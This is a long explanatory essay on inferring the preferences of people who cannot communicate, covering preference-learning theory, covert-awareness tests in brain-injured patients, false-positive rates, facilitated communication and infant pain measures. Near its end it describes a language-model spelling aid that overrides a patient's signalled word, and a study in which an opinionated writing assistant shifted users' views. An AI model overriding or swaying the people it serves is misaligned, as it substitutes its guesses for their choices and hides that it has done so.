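One way to infer more preferences is to assume that a person's preferences are connected. De Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, does not want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, because it would threaten other things the cousin surely values. On this approach, the value of an outcome to a person is its value in itself plus the difference they expect it to make to other things they value. A woman who gets a flu jab, for example, presumably wants to avoid flu. However, the method depends on the person's beliefs about the effects of an outcome, and a baby has no beliefs about vaccines. The calculation would have to use the doctor's beliefs, and it would identify one of the baby's interests rather than something the baby wants now.

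The theorem also covers only behaviour. In a poker example from their appendix, Alice calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob and judge from his confidence that she will lose. The action is the same, but somebody who could inspect the steps that produced it could tell the two cases apart. This is a reason to look at brain activity as well as video. Doing so still requires an assumption about which activity stands for what. In a discussion under Armstrong's follow-up, *Figuring out what Alice wants*, one critic doubts that neuroscience can yet support such an assumption. The same critic notes that somebody has to decide how far reflexes express values. Armstrong thinks they don't, which would settle how to treat the baby's reflex but not whether a particular head turn was a reflex.

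The computer scientist Stuart Russell questioned whether any of this matters in practice. Garry Kasparov beat the computer Deep Blue in a game in 1997, and it would be ridiculous to suppose that he was trying to lose and failed. Armstrong replies in *Large language models can provide "normative assumptions" for learning human preferences* that he has tried to lose to his young daughter at chess and failed, because she missed the trick he had left for her. The idea is ridiculous for Kasparov because of everything people know about champions and prize money. Russell is right that ordinary cases rarely cause trouble, but observers often know the least about people who cannot communicate.

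### How wrong the model can be

Every model of a person is partly wrong, so we need to know how much its errors affect the preferences inferred from it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, find that very mild mistakes in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function. They also cite work showing that a wrong list of the person's options can be catastrophic. For example, the man from the crash could not press his call button, but a system that assumed he could would infer that he did not want a nurse.

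Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They prove that a tiny error in the model of a person's behaviour can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred preferences, but their proof constructs a person who deviates from the model at exactly the actions the observer happened to see. Under a further condition, the expected error about preferences is at most proportional to the average error in the model, so better models give better estimates. The condition is roughly that once an action has become less attractive as a reward grows, it never becomes more attractive again. Their simulations and a test with human players of a simple video game supported this. But a baby who reaches for a toy she likes and turns away from one that overexcites her might break the condition, and nobody has shown that it holds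 for infants.

Simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021) showed that identifying the right kind of irrationality often helped a great deal, even when the estimate of its strength was wrong. In the spoon example, this suggests finding out whether reflexes turn her head at all before estimating whether they do so on 40% or 60% of offers. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) holds that nobody can realistically remove all ambiguity and error, except possibly in very narrow domains. A mealtime with four explanations and a spare banana is a fairly narrow domain, but whether a life is worth prolonging is a much broader question.

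Engineers can avoid writing a model of how behaviour reflects preferences by hand if they have examples of behaviour from people whose preferences they already know. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trained a system to infer rewards directly from behaviour, and on simulated robot tasks it worked even with very poor demonstrations. The system needs the same kind of behaviour in training and in use. A team could train it on films of toddlers who turn from the spoon and then say "all done", but applying it to younger babies would assume that they turn away for the same reasons.

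### Shared biology and evolutionary function

The most obvious assumption is that people with similar bodies feel similar things. Adults say that needles hurt, and babies have the same kinds of nerves, so needles probably hurt babies too. Researchers can test whether a bodily sign rises and falls with what people say they feel, then look for that sign in people who cannot report their feelings. They have done this with brain activity during pain.

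The inference is weaker when a person's body works differently from the bodies of the people used for comparison. A child with Prader-Willi syndrome, a genetic condition, can stay hungry after a large meal, so the size of the meal is poor evidence that she has had enough. Some people are born unable to feel pain, and people whose faces are paralysed cannot grimace. Where possible, the comparison should be with people who have the same condition and can describe it. That is hard for the man from the crash, because his injury may have broken the connection between what he feels and the signs he shows.

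Evolution offers an explanation of why signs exist. A forum proposal, *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, claims that evolutionary theory can explain both what humans value and when they are likely to be mistaken. Inferring preferences requires separating the two, with a reward function for the values and a planner that accounts for the mistakes. Crying presumably persists because it brings help, which favours reading it as a sign of need rather than contentment. The proposal concedes that such hypotheses are easier to suggest than to test. A fair test would fix the prediction in advance, for instance that a certain cry stops when a parent arrives but not when a machine delivers milk.

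Armstrong and Mindermann object that this approach treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's, which they regard as certainly false. Confirming the function of crying would explain why babies in general cry, but a cry could bring milk whether or not a particular baby is miserable. The approach is weakest for people in unusual circumstances, such as a baby born fourteen weeks early who lies in a lit room with a tube in her throat, because natural selection never shaped signals for them.

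### Developmental psychology

Studies of development can narrow the choice of model by showing what children of a given age can usually perceive, remember and do on purpose. If eight-month-old babies can control their heads well, the reflex model becomes less plausible. An experimenter can test control directly by giving a movement a consequence, such as playing a song whenever a baby turns her head left. If she turns left more often while turning starts the song, at least some of her turns are under her control.

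Infants are also still learning which actions get them what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) examines what an observer can infer from watching such a learner. An observer who assumes only that the learner's mistakes shrink towards zero on average can work out its favourite action in each situation, but in general can infer nothing about how it ranks the others. Inferring that ranking requires a stronger assumption, for example that the learner chooses worse actions less often in a regular way. The proofs are about mathematical learners, but they suggest that watching a baby could reveal her favourite food well before it reveals whether she dislikes carrot more than peas.

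Averages by age mislead when development is unusual. For a premature baby, an estimator has to decide whether to count age from birth or from the due date. A forty-year-old man with a profound disability may resemble a nine-month-old baby on some test, but he has had decades to learn what his movements do, and he may have a motor disorder that makes his head turn when he is pleased. Testing whether his movements change with their consequences is more informative than any table of averages by age.

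### Human judgment and language models trained on it

People constantly infer one another's preferences and often agree, for example that someone is angry or too drunk to think clearly. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that humans must share assumptions beyond simplicity. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong proposes extracting these assumptions and giving them to AI systems. Critics in the discussion reply that the assumptions are as hard to extract as preferences, and that a system that copied one person's judgments about another would also copy that person's mistakes.

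Agreement among judges is easy to measure, but the judges can all be wrong. A better check is to have people judge someone whose preference will become known later, such as a toddler about to learn the word "more", or predict which food a baby will take next. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that American and Indian observers explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, so judges from one hospital may share a local way of interpreting signs. Strangers are least accurate with people whose bodies are unusual, because they read a stiff or twisted face as if it were an ordinary one. A mother who knows that one particular sound means "enough" has learned a different rule, which the estimator should record as hers and test.

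Language models are trained on many descriptions of people and their motives. Armstrong asked GPT-3, now a very old model, whether Kasparov wanted to win after a weak queen move. Its answer was that he definitely did in a match for $700,000, but that he probably cared more about encouraging his young daughter in a game with her. These few examples were not scored, but they show how text can supply context that the move lacks. A language model can also fill in part of the formula. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) uses one to estimate how likely an action is given a goal and a belief. At a mealtime, a model used this way would suggest the likelihoods for the spoon, and the father could see them and object.

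Armstrong cautions that the model works from descriptions, so a person or camera software must first put the movement into words. Writing "she refused the spoon" instead of "she turned her head left" already assumes a preference. One quick check is to give the model both wordings and compare its answers. The answers also depend on the model's training. A commenter on Armstrong's post got the same sensible answers from a version trained on human feedback but various unhelpful ones from the original version, so some of the apparent judgment came from the company's choices about that training.

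Language models are likely to be least reliable for the people this method is meant to serve. Most writing about faces and gestures describes typical ones, and much of the writing about people with profound disabilities is by others. A mother's rule for interpreting one of her child's sounds may never have been written down. A carer can put the rule in the prompt, but then the useful assumption comes from the carer, and matching output from the model is not independent evidence for it.

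## Testing whether the person can answer after all

The man from the motorcycle crash may be able to answer some questions about his care himself, such as whether he is in pain or wants the radio on. His answers would need checking, but they would depend on far fewer assumptions than inferences from his behaviour, so testing whether he can answer comes first.

Hudson, Seagreaves and Maiga (2026) report in *Updates in Management of Acute Disorders of Consciousness After Traumatic Injury* that as many as 40% of patients who look vegetative on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a quick score of eye, speech and movement responses, turn out to be minimally conscious on a longer examination, the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised. Awareness can come and go within minutes, and sedatives, weakness or aphasia can hide it, so a doctor who examines the man only once, an hour after his painkillers, could miss it. Hudson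 and her colleagues therefore want doctors to repeat the longer examination.

### Following a command without moving

Some patients do not respond to commands even when doctors examine them repeatedly. In 2006 the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and his colleagues used fMRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, to scan a young woman who had been in a vegetative state for five months. They asked her to imagine playing tennis, and then to imagine walking through her home. Imagining tennis activates an area that helps to plan movements, and imagining a walk activates areas used for navigation, so researchers can tell the two tasks apart on a scan. Her brain responded to each task much as healthy volunteers' brains did, according to *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury*, a later review.

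Critics suggested that the word "tennis" might have set off the activity automatically. Owen, Coleman and colleagues (2007), in *Response to Comments on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"*, answered that additional data ruled this out. The activity had also lasted about half a minute, until they told her to rest, which is long for a reflex to a single word. According to The Psychologist, the neurologist Lionel Naccache asked why the woman never moved on purpose if she was conscious, since her motor pathways were intact. He also warned against generalising from her to other vegetative patients, most of whom have far more brain damage.

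An EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, serves the same purpose at the bedside and costs much less. A recorded voice tells the patient to keep opening and closing a hand, then to stop, and repeats both instructions many times. Moving a hand, or imagining it, weakens certain rhythms over the motor areas. Software either compares the strength of these rhythms after the two instructions, or learns from part of the recording to identify which instruction was given and is then tested on the rest.

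Two kinds of mental imagery can also be used to answer yes-or-no questions. Monti, Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues (2010), in *Willful modulation of brain activity in disorders of consciousness*, scanned 54 patients, and five produced the right brain activity on command. The team then asked one of the five, a man nobody ever managed to communicate with at the bedside, six simple questions about his life, such as whether his father's name was Alexander. He was to imagine tennis for one answer and walking through his home for the other. His brain activity matched the correct answer to five of the questions, and he produced no clear activity on the sixth. Guessing would get five out of five right about 3% of the time.

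The method is hard for someone with a brain injury. The man from the crash would have to understand the code, remember it while he thought about the question, and then keep imagining for half a minute at a time. If he failed at any of this, his results would look exactly like those of someone who was not conscious. Hawkins describes a patient who showed no response on an imagery test, later recovered, and reported that she had understood the task and tried to do it.

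### How many patients respond

By most estimates, 15 to 25% of unresponsive patients follow commands in this hidden way. Bodien and colleagues found that 60 of 241 patients did, or a quarter. Hidden responses were more common after a traumatic injury (36%) than after cardiac arrest (9%), and the rate at their six hospitals ranged from 2% to 45%. The hospitals recruited different patients and used different tasks and analyses, so nobody can say how much of that range reflects differences between the patients.

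The tests also miss many people. Bodien and colleagues gave them to 112 patients who followed commands or spoke intelligibly at the bedside, and only 43 (38%) responded. In a much smaller study, *Functional MRI Motor Imagery Tasks to Detect Command Following*, scans detected imagined tennis in nine of ten healthy people but in none of the three patients who could follow a spoken command. A negative scan is therefore weak evidence that a patient is unaware.

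It is less obvious how far to trust a positive result. Among Bodien's patients who did not follow commands at the bedside, 46% of those who had both an fMRI and an EEG test were positive on at least one, compared with 18% of those who had only fMRI and 13% of those who had only EEG. Using both methods may detect more of the people who are aware, but it also adds another opportunity for a false positive. The two methods agreed little more often than chance would predict. Bodien and colleagues suggest that awareness fluctuated between tests or that the methods measure different abilities, which may be right. False positives would also produce disagreement, and the study could not count them in patients whose true state was unknown.

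### Movements too small to see

A patient may also be moving too slightly for anyone to notice. *Computer vision detects covert voluntary facial movements in unresponsive brain injury patients* (Cheng, Swarna and colleagues, 2025) tested a program called SeeMe on 37 patients who had arrived at hospital in a coma. The program tracks individual pores on the face, with a resolution of about 0.2 mm. The patients heard "open your eyes", "stick out your tongue" or "show me a smile" through headphones in blocks of ten, with at least half a minute between commands. SeeMe classified a video as positive if the relevant part of the face moved after at least three of the ten commands.

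SeeMe detected a response to "open your eyes" in 30 of the 36 patients with usable videos, while clinicians saw eye-opening in 25. (The percentages in the paper fit 35 patients rather than 36.) On average, SeeMe detected eye-opening 4.1 days before the clinicians did. It was earlier than the clinicians in 16 of the 30 patients, at the same time in 11 and later in three. It also detected mouth movements in 16 of the 17 patients whose mouths were not hidden by breathing tubes.

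But people can open their eyes to a voice without understanding it, and the clinicians' measure counted any eye-opening, with or without speech. To test whether the movements matched the commands, Cheng and colleagues trained a second program to predict the command from the movement alone. It was right for 81% of the eye commands, 47% of the smile commands and 37% of the tongue commands, when chance would be about 33%. So the eye response seems fairly specific to its command, but the tongue result is barely above chance. The researchers also split the clips at random, so the program may have been trained and tested on the same faces.

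The main paper gives no figure for how often SeeMe calls a video positive when nobody has spoken. Suppose, for illustration, that a patient's face happens to move enough in 20% of the intervals. Chance alone would then produce movement in at least three of ten intervals in 32% of videos, and a patient with five videos would have an 86% chance of at least one positive. The team already recorded a silent minute before every block of commands, so it could easily add longer silent recordings with pretend commands to measure the false positive rate.

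SeeMe detected responses in five patients who never followed a command for a clinician during the study. Three of them regained consciousness before leaving hospital. This is encouraging, but some coma patients recover regardless of what a camera detects.

### Positive results when nobody gave a command

Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026) did the missing check for EEG in a preprint, *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following on Electroencephalograms*. They took recordings of patients to whom researchers had given no commands, marked times on each recording as though a voice had asked for a hand movement at those moments, and ran ten published analyses for command-following. Many of the patients were probably awake and fully aware, but they could not have followed a command that was never given, so every positive result was false.

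Three of the ten analyses gave positive results for between 14% and 23% of 974 hospital patients, against a benchmark of 5%. The other seven gave positive results for between 0% and 6.9%. The team then settled all the rules before repeating the exercise on 730 new patients, and the same three analyses failed again. They also gave positive results for many patients who were in a coma a day after cardiac arrest.

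| Analysis | First patients | New patients | Coma after cardiac arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfine 2011, which compares brain rhythms | 23.3% | 22.9% | 11.5% |
| The same with a corrected variance | 0.6% | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| du Bois 2026, which selects patients for training with a brain-computer interface | 22.2% | 24.8% | 27.3% |
| Guger 2018, which asks patients to count touches | 13.8% | 12.5% | 14.0% |

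(The team tried the corrected variance on 342 of the first patients.)

The three analyses go wrong for different reasons. Goldfine's takes several measurements of each rhythm from the few seconds after each command and treats them as independent evidence, but a patient who is drowsy in those seconds will be drowsy in all of the measurements. Gorenshtein and colleagues recalculated the uncertainty by leaving out one whole command at a time. The variance, which measures that uncertainty, was about four times as large as it would be if the measurements were independent. They settled on this correction before looking at the new patients, and it reduced false calls from 22.9% to 0.8%, or six patients out of 722.

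The du Bois analysis searches many settings and moments for the best result, which tends to look good even by chance. It classified 38% of recordings of pure random noise as positive. The original publication describes a check that reruns the analysis with the commands shuffled, and adding it cut false positives among the new patients to 1.8%. Guger's test has a low threshold. The software guesses which of eight places the patient was attending to, and three correct guesses out of ten are enough to pass. Random guessing would pass about 12% of the time.

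Repeating a test makes false positives more likely if one success is enough to pass. Guger's rule allows two runs, and 24.5% of patients passed at least one. Among 639 patients with seven runs, the share who had passed at least once rose from 14% after the first run to 63% after the seventh. Doctors have good reason to repeat the test because awareness fluctuates, but they need to raise the threshold for passing with each added run.

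None of this shows that the patients in the original studies were unaware. Those patients heard real commands, and their doctors may have prepared the recordings differently. Gorenshtein and colleagues rebuilt most of the analyses from written descriptions, without the original software or a review by the people who devised them. When they wrote a second version of the du Bois analysis from the same publication, it classified 96% of a sample as positive, compared with 26.5% for the first version, mostly because of one choice missing from the publication. This is a limitation of the preprint, but it is also alarming for the field, because two hospitals could follow the same paper and reach opposite conclusions about the same patient.

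### What a positive result is worth

Suppose that 1,000 patients like the man from the crash take Goldfine's test, and that 200 of them can follow commands, which is in the middle of the usual estimates. The published version detected 98.4% of the recorded sessions of real imagery, so it would find about 197 of the 200. It would also call 22.9% of the other 800 positive, or about 183 patients. A positive result would then be right in 197 of 380 cases, or about 52% of the time, which is weak grounds for telling the man's wife that he can hear her.

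The corrected version detected 93.4% of real sessions, slightly fewer than the uncorrected one. It would find about 187 of the 200 true responders and wrongly identify about six of the other people as responders, so about 97% of its positive results would be correct. Compared with the uncorrected version, it would miss ten more true responders but avoid more than 170 false positives. The 97% figure also depends on how common hidden responses are.

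| Share who can really follow commands | Positive is right, published version | Positive is right, corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 30% | 92% |
| 20% | 52% | 97% |
| 36% | 71% | 99% |

The detection figures in these calculations are probably too high. They come from 61 sessions in which 23 stroke patients alternated between resting and imagining a hand movement, and nobody has measured the same thing in unresponsive patients. Using other methods, Bodien and colleagues detected only 38% of patients who could follow commands at the bedside. If the corrected test had the same detection rate, a positive would still be right about 92% of the time. But a negative would be much weaker evidence, lowering the chance that the man can follow commands only from 20% to about 14%. This result supports Hawkins's argument that staff should presume consciousness and treat possible pain whatever the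 scan shows.

The false-call rates are also uncertain, because they come from patients who heard nothing. The brain of someone who does not understand a spoken command may still react to its sound. A better control would give some patients real instructions and others meaningless speech with the same rhythm and loudness.

Even the 20% is shaky, because it comes from tests of this kind. If p is the true share of patients who can follow commands, d the detection rate and f the false-call rate, the share who test positive is

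q = p · d + (1 − p) · f

and solving for p gives (q − f) / (d − f). Take q as 25%, which is what Bodien and colleagues observed. With 98.4% detection and 22.9% false calls, the true share would be about 3%. With 38% detection and 0.8% false calls, it would be about 65%. Neither is a serious estimate, since their hospitals used a mixture of tests, but "one in four" is a count of positive tests, and the number of aware patients could be well above or below it.

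### From a response to an answer

If the man's test is positive and the result is right, his wife knows that he can do something when told to, but she doesn't yet have a way to ask him anything. Goldfine's test compares imagining with resting, and any effort to do the task might produce the difference. For him to answer yes with one kind of imagery and no with another, the software must be able to tell the two apart. When Gorenshtein and colleagues compared imagined movements of the left and right hand in 47 people with recent strokes, the published version of the test detected a difference in 10.6% of them and the corrected version in 4.3%. So a test that almost always detects effort can be nearly useless for conversation. Imagery could instead mean yes and rest mean no, but then a patient who had fallen asleep would appear to answer no to every question.

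Some equipment makes communication seem closer than it is. In *Motor imagery-based brain-computer interface for differential diagnosis in prolonged disorders of consciousness*, Liu, Ge and colleagues (2025) asked 31 patients to imagine clenching a fist. If an "attention index" passed a threshold, an inflatable glove closed the patient's hand and the computer gave a congratulatory message. Reported accuracy was 55% for minimally conscious patients and 38% for unresponsive ones. But the index is only the ratio of two brain rhythms at one electrode on the forehead, and accuracy is how often it passed the threshold. The study did not decode any answers or compare them with the truth, though a relative who sees the patient's hand close may understandably think the patient has answered.

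The obvious way to test a person's yes and no is to ask questions with known answers. In *Evaluation of residual cognition in patients with disorders of consciousness*, researchers shone near-infrared light through the skull to measure blood oxygen while they asked patients about their family name, their occupation and the number of seasons in a year. Some questions gave a false name or job, so the right answer was no. Without such questions, a patient who always answers yes, or a faulty machine that always registers yes, would get a perfect score. There should be about as many noes as yeses, in random order.

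Researchers should also ask enough questions and report the results of everyone they tested. Relias Media's *Sometimes Coma Is Not a Coma* describes a study in which one vegetative patient answered all four questions correctly. Someone guessing would do that one time in sixteen. The researchers did not report on any other patients who may have failed. If ten patients had each guessed four times, there would be about a 48% chance that at least one got all four right.

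Repetition helps if the errors are independent. Suppose that the man's yes or no comes through correctly 70% of the time. If the team asks the same question five times and takes the majority, the chance that the majority is right is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

or about 84%. This is fine for choosing a radio station but not for stopping a ventilator, where one wrong answer in six would be intolerable. To reach 95% he would need to answer about fifteen times. At roughly five minutes per answer in a scanner, that is more than an hour of concentration on one question.

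Real errors also tend to cluster. Suppose that the 70% is an average of good days, when 90% of his answers come through correctly, and bad days, when his answers are no better than coin tosses. Five repeats on a single day then raise the average accuracy to only about 75%, because they don't help on bad days. It would help more to open each session with a few known-answer questions, stop if he fails them, and repeat important questions on another day. If he has the code backwards, repeating a question makes the wrong answer look more certain. Asking the question the other way round ("Do you want the radio off?" after "Do you want the radio on?") exposes a bias towards yes, but only questions with known answers can expose a reversed code.

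Whether he can usefully answer also depends on the question. Questions about pain, music, visitors and the position of his head suit a yes or no, and if the nurse gets the radio wrong, she can switch it off again. Consent to treatment is much harder. Hawkins points out that a patient would have to understand the risks, benefits and alternatives, and that people in this condition tire quickly and lose attention. She expects that only a small subset will ever give informed consent this way, but she thinks asking still has value. Even if his yes to "Do you want to go on living?" is read accurately, it expresses what he wants now, and he may not know how badly he is hurt or what recovery is likely. His answer deserves a great deal of weight, but his wife would want to know what he thought the alternatives were.

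### Checking that the answer is the person's own

In facilitated communication, a person who does not speak points to letters while a helper supports their hand or arm. The method spread widely around 1990, and many parents read fluent, affectionate sentences from children whom doctors had thought incapable of writing them. The obvious question was whether the children or their helpers were choosing the letters.

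A tester can easily check whether typed answers come from the person or the helper by showing each a picture the other can't see and asking the person to type what they saw. Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues did this in *An Experimental Assessment of Facilitated Communication* (1993), with twelve autistic people and their usual helpers. The typed answers were never correct when only the typist had seen a picture, and they sometimes matched the helper's picture when the two had seen different ones. In another case, the authorities had removed a teenager from home after typed messages accused her family of sexual abuse. When a tester showed her a key and her helper a cup, the typed answer was "cup".

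The helpers sincerely felt the other person's hand leading theirs. Psychologists later asked volunteers to sense another person's answers to easy questions through tiny movements of the fingers. The volunteers answered far more questions correctly than they would have by guessing, although the other person had never heard the questions. The volunteers had supplied the answers themselves and credited them to the other person. So a helper's or mother's confidence is very weak evidence of who is answering.

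The same test works for channels that seem more trustworthy. Suppose the man's wife is sure he squeezes her hand for yes. A tester can play him questions through headphones so that she can't hear them, half with the answer yes and half with the answer no. She reports whether he squeezed after each question, before anyone tells her what it was. If the squeezes still match the correct answers, she has found something better than most scanners offer. If they don't, her hopes may have influenced what she felt, or he may have had a bad morning, so it's worth trying again on another day with the same precautions. Software needs blinding too, because a program that receives the question along with the brain signal can work out the likely answer from the question alone.

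Results from a machine can be misleading even when no helper touches the patient. *Brain–Computer Interface–Based Communication in the Completely Locked-In State* (Chaudhary, Xia and colleagues, 2017) claimed that four people with motor neurone disease, who could no longer move even their eyes, had answered yes or no through near-infrared measurements with about 70% accuracy. Some of them reportedly answered that they were happy. The computer scientist Martin Spüler reanalysed the data and found no evidence that the answers were better than chance. In 2019 Germany's main research funder found scientific misconduct, in part because the team had not recorded and analysed the data as fully as the paper implied, and the journal retracted the paper. The senior author, Niels Birbaumer, disputed the findings. The patients' families had believed for a time that they were talking with them, but the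 retraction left the families with no evidence from the study about whether the four were happy or could think.

Two of the same researchers later contributed to a stronger result, reported in *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* (2022). Surgeons had implanted electrodes in the motor cortex of a man with motor neurone disease. A computer turned the firing of nearby nerve cells into a tone, and he learned to raise its pitch for yes and lower it for no. The computer then read out groups of letters, and single letters within a group, for him to accept or refuse. He spelled about one letter a minute. On 44 of the 107 days when he tried to spell, he produced something intelligible, including requests for particular foods and a message of love to his son.

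There are two reasons to believe this result. The team could test his control separately from his messages by asking him to match a high or a low tone. He also spelled freely, so his messages contained details that nobody had offered him as options. Still, the history of the earlier paper is a good reason to want an independent group to repeat the work. The study involved only one man, who began training while he still had some eye movement, so it doesn't show that others in his condition could do the same.

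Spelling at one letter a minute is very slow, and language models can help. In *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users with ALS* (2024), Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues had a model expand abbreviations into full sentences, and two people who typed with their eyes wrote 29 to 60% faster. These users could see the suggestions and reject bad ones, which would be much harder for someone whose only signal is weak and noisy.

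Imagine that the man from the crash is choosing between two words, "stop" and "more", while a nurse moves his stiff arm. The decoder reads his signal correctly 70% of the time, and today it reads "stop". The device also contains a language model which, from the conversation so far, gives "more" a probability of 95%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that he meant "stop" is

0.7 × 0.05 / (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95) ≈ 0.11

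so the device prints "more". He would have to signal "stop" four times running before it printed what he meant. For most people on most days the model's guess would be the better one, which is why engineers build devices like this. But it overrules a person most often when he wants something that people in his position don't usually want, and those are the occasions when his family most needs to hear from him. The printed message will be fluent and plausible in either case, so nobody reading it will notice.

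Text prediction can also change what people mean to say. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had about 1,500 people write about social media, some of them with an assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant shifted both what people wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards. These were healthy adults who could delete any suggestion with a keystroke. It seems reasonable to guess that the effect is larger in someone who needs a minute's effort to refuse each suggestion.

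The team can test how much of a message comes from the device by feeding it signals recorded while the person was resting, or his real signals in shuffled order. If sensible sentences still appear, they are coming from the language model. The device should also log his selections before prediction changes them, so that his wife can see whether he chose eleven letters of a sentence or only two. Prediction can safely finish a request for the blue blanket. For anything about treatment, he should spell the important words himself or confirm the finished sentence with a separate yes or no decoded without the language model, and the choices should always include "none of these."

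## Reading pain, comfort and choice in infants

Into the 1980s, surgeons routinely operated on newborns who had been given a muscle blocker, which stops all movement, but not adequate pain relief. These operations included open-heart surgery, according to Practical Ethics, a University of Oxford blog. Early researchers took babies' crying and pulling away from painful things for reflexes and concluded that pain was not processed in the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, according to *fMRI reveals neural activity overlap between adult and infant pain* (Goksan, Hartley and colleagues, 2015). Doctors also feared that strong painkillers would stop a frail baby's breathing.

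A baby given a muscle blocker lies still however much an operation hurts, so doctors could not see the movements that might have corrected them. In 1987 Kanwaljeet Anand and his colleagues published a trial that measured stress hormones, which a muscle blocker does not hide. They gave 16 premature babies nitrous oxide and a muscle blocker, the usual drugs for a heart operation, and gave eight of them the strong painkiller fentanyl as well. The eight without fentanyl released more stress hormones and had more complications afterwards. Hormones can rise without any feeling, so the trial did not prove that the babies had been in pain, but it gave doctors a reason to treat babies for pain even if they felt none.

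Practice has changed, but babies still often go without painkillers. Goksan and colleagues cite a review of intensive care which found that babies had an average of 11 painful procedures a day and that 60% of the babies received no painkilling drug.

### What each measure picks up

Researchers call a stimulus noxious if it damages tissue or threatens to. The term applies to the stimulus, whatever the baby feels. *Improving the treatment of infant pain* (Moultrie, Slater and Hartley, 2017) traces the signal from a heel prick. Nerves carry it to the spinal cord, which triggers a reflex that pulls the leg away. The signal then reaches the brainstem, which changes the heart rate and produces a grimace and a cry, and passes through the thalamus to the cortex. Each measure of infant pain records the signal at one of these points or a later effect of it.

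| Measure | What it records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural scales | Grimaces, cries and movements | Hunger and restraint also make babies cry, and a sick or sedated baby may hardly move |
| Heart rate and blood oxygen | The body's general arousal | They change with distress of any kind |
| Stress hormones | Strain over minutes or hours | They may not respond to a single needle |
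| Leg reflex | Activity in the spinal cord | In very young babies a light touch also sets it off |
| Near-infrared light through the skull | Blood oxygen near the brain's surface | Blood flow is an uncertain guide to nerve activity in an immature brain |
| EEG | Electrical activity within a second of the needle | It covers brief, sharp events and not hours of soreness |
| fMRI | Which regions of the brain respond | The baby must lie in a scanner, and the same regions have other functions |

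Hospitals mostly use behavioural scales, because a nurse can score them with only a chart and a monitor. The Premature Infant Pain Profile (PIPP) gives up to three points each for a bulging brow, squeezed eyes and a deepened fold between the nose and mouth. It adds points for changes in heart rate and blood oxygen, and adjusts for the baby's age and alertness. A total of 6 or less counts as mild or no pain, and more than 12 as severe pain.

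Trained observers apply the facial part very consistently. In Green, Hartley and colleagues (2018), *Behavioural discrimination of noxious stimuli in infants is dependent on brain maturation*, the reliability between two observers was 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement. But two observers who agree about a grimace could still both be wrong about its cause. A baby may cry because somebody is holding her hand still for the needle. Moultrie and colleagues suggest this is one reason trials of numbing creams have produced conflicting results.

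Hormone levels are more useful for judging pain during a long operation than during a quick needle prick. Jones, Fabrizi and colleagues (2017) measured the stress hormone cortisol in babies' saliva before and after a heel prick in *Nociceptive Cortical Activity Is Dissociated from Nociceptive Behavior in Newborn Human Infants*. The median was 0.38 micrograms per decilitre before and 0.30 after, which was not a significant change.

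### Comparing babies' brains with adults'

Adults in a scanner can say what a pinprick feels like, so a matching response in a baby's brain is some reason to think she feels something similar. Goksan and colleagues pressed a blunt-tipped probe against the feet of ten adults and ten healthy newborns less than a week old. The adults mostly described the feeling as pricking or sharp.

Of the 20 brain regions that responded in adults, 18 also responded in the babies. One of them, the anterior cingulate cortex, matters especially because its activity in adults tracks how unpleasant a pain is. The babies also seemed more sensitive. A force of 128 millinewtons, roughly the weight of 13 grams, activated 14% of the babies' brain volume but less than 1% of the adults'. Four times that force activated only 9% of the adults' brain volume.

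The two missing regions were the amygdala, which in adults seems to attach fear to pain, and the orbitofrontal cortex, which helps to judge how good or bad something is. Goksan and colleagues therefore think that newborns may not feel everything adults dislike about pain, although their experience is probably similar to that of adults.

The scans were also poor at measuring how much the probe hurt. In adults, activity in 11 regions rose significantly with the force of the probe, but in the babies it did not rise significantly in any region. Babies may be less able to distinguish strong stimuli from weak ones, or ten babies and three forces may have been too few to detect an effect.

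Inferring an experience from brain activity is risky because one region can respond to many things. Suppose a pattern appears after 90% of painful events and 45% of surprising but harmless ones. If the two kinds of event are equally common, only 67% of the events that produce the pattern are painful. The inference therefore depends on how often the pattern appears without pain, which nobody can measure directly in newborns.

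### A template for the brain's response

EEG is more practical than fMRI because a nurse can prick a baby's heel in the cot while electrodes record the response. Hartley, Duff and colleagues (2017), in *Nociceptive brain activity as a measure of analgesic efficacy in infants*, set out to create a template of the brain's response to a noxious event, so that other teams would not have to search for it in their own data. They compared the responses of 18 full-term babies to noxious and harmless stimuli. The responses differed most at the top of the head, about half a second after the stimulus. The researchers used the shape of that wave as the template and scaled it so that the average response to a heel prick has a size of 1. Software measures another baby's response by stretching or shrinking the template until it fits her recording.

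The team then tested the template on babies whose data had not been used to define it. In 14 babies, they compared responses to a mild noxious probe with responses to sounds, flashes of light and ordinary touch. They also tried the template on 12 premature babies of 34 to 36 weeks, and compared it with the facial responses of 28 babies who needed a heel prick. Finally, they put numbing cream on one foot of each of 12 babies and found that it reduced the response. The cream blocks the signal in the skin, so a measure of pain should fall when it is used.

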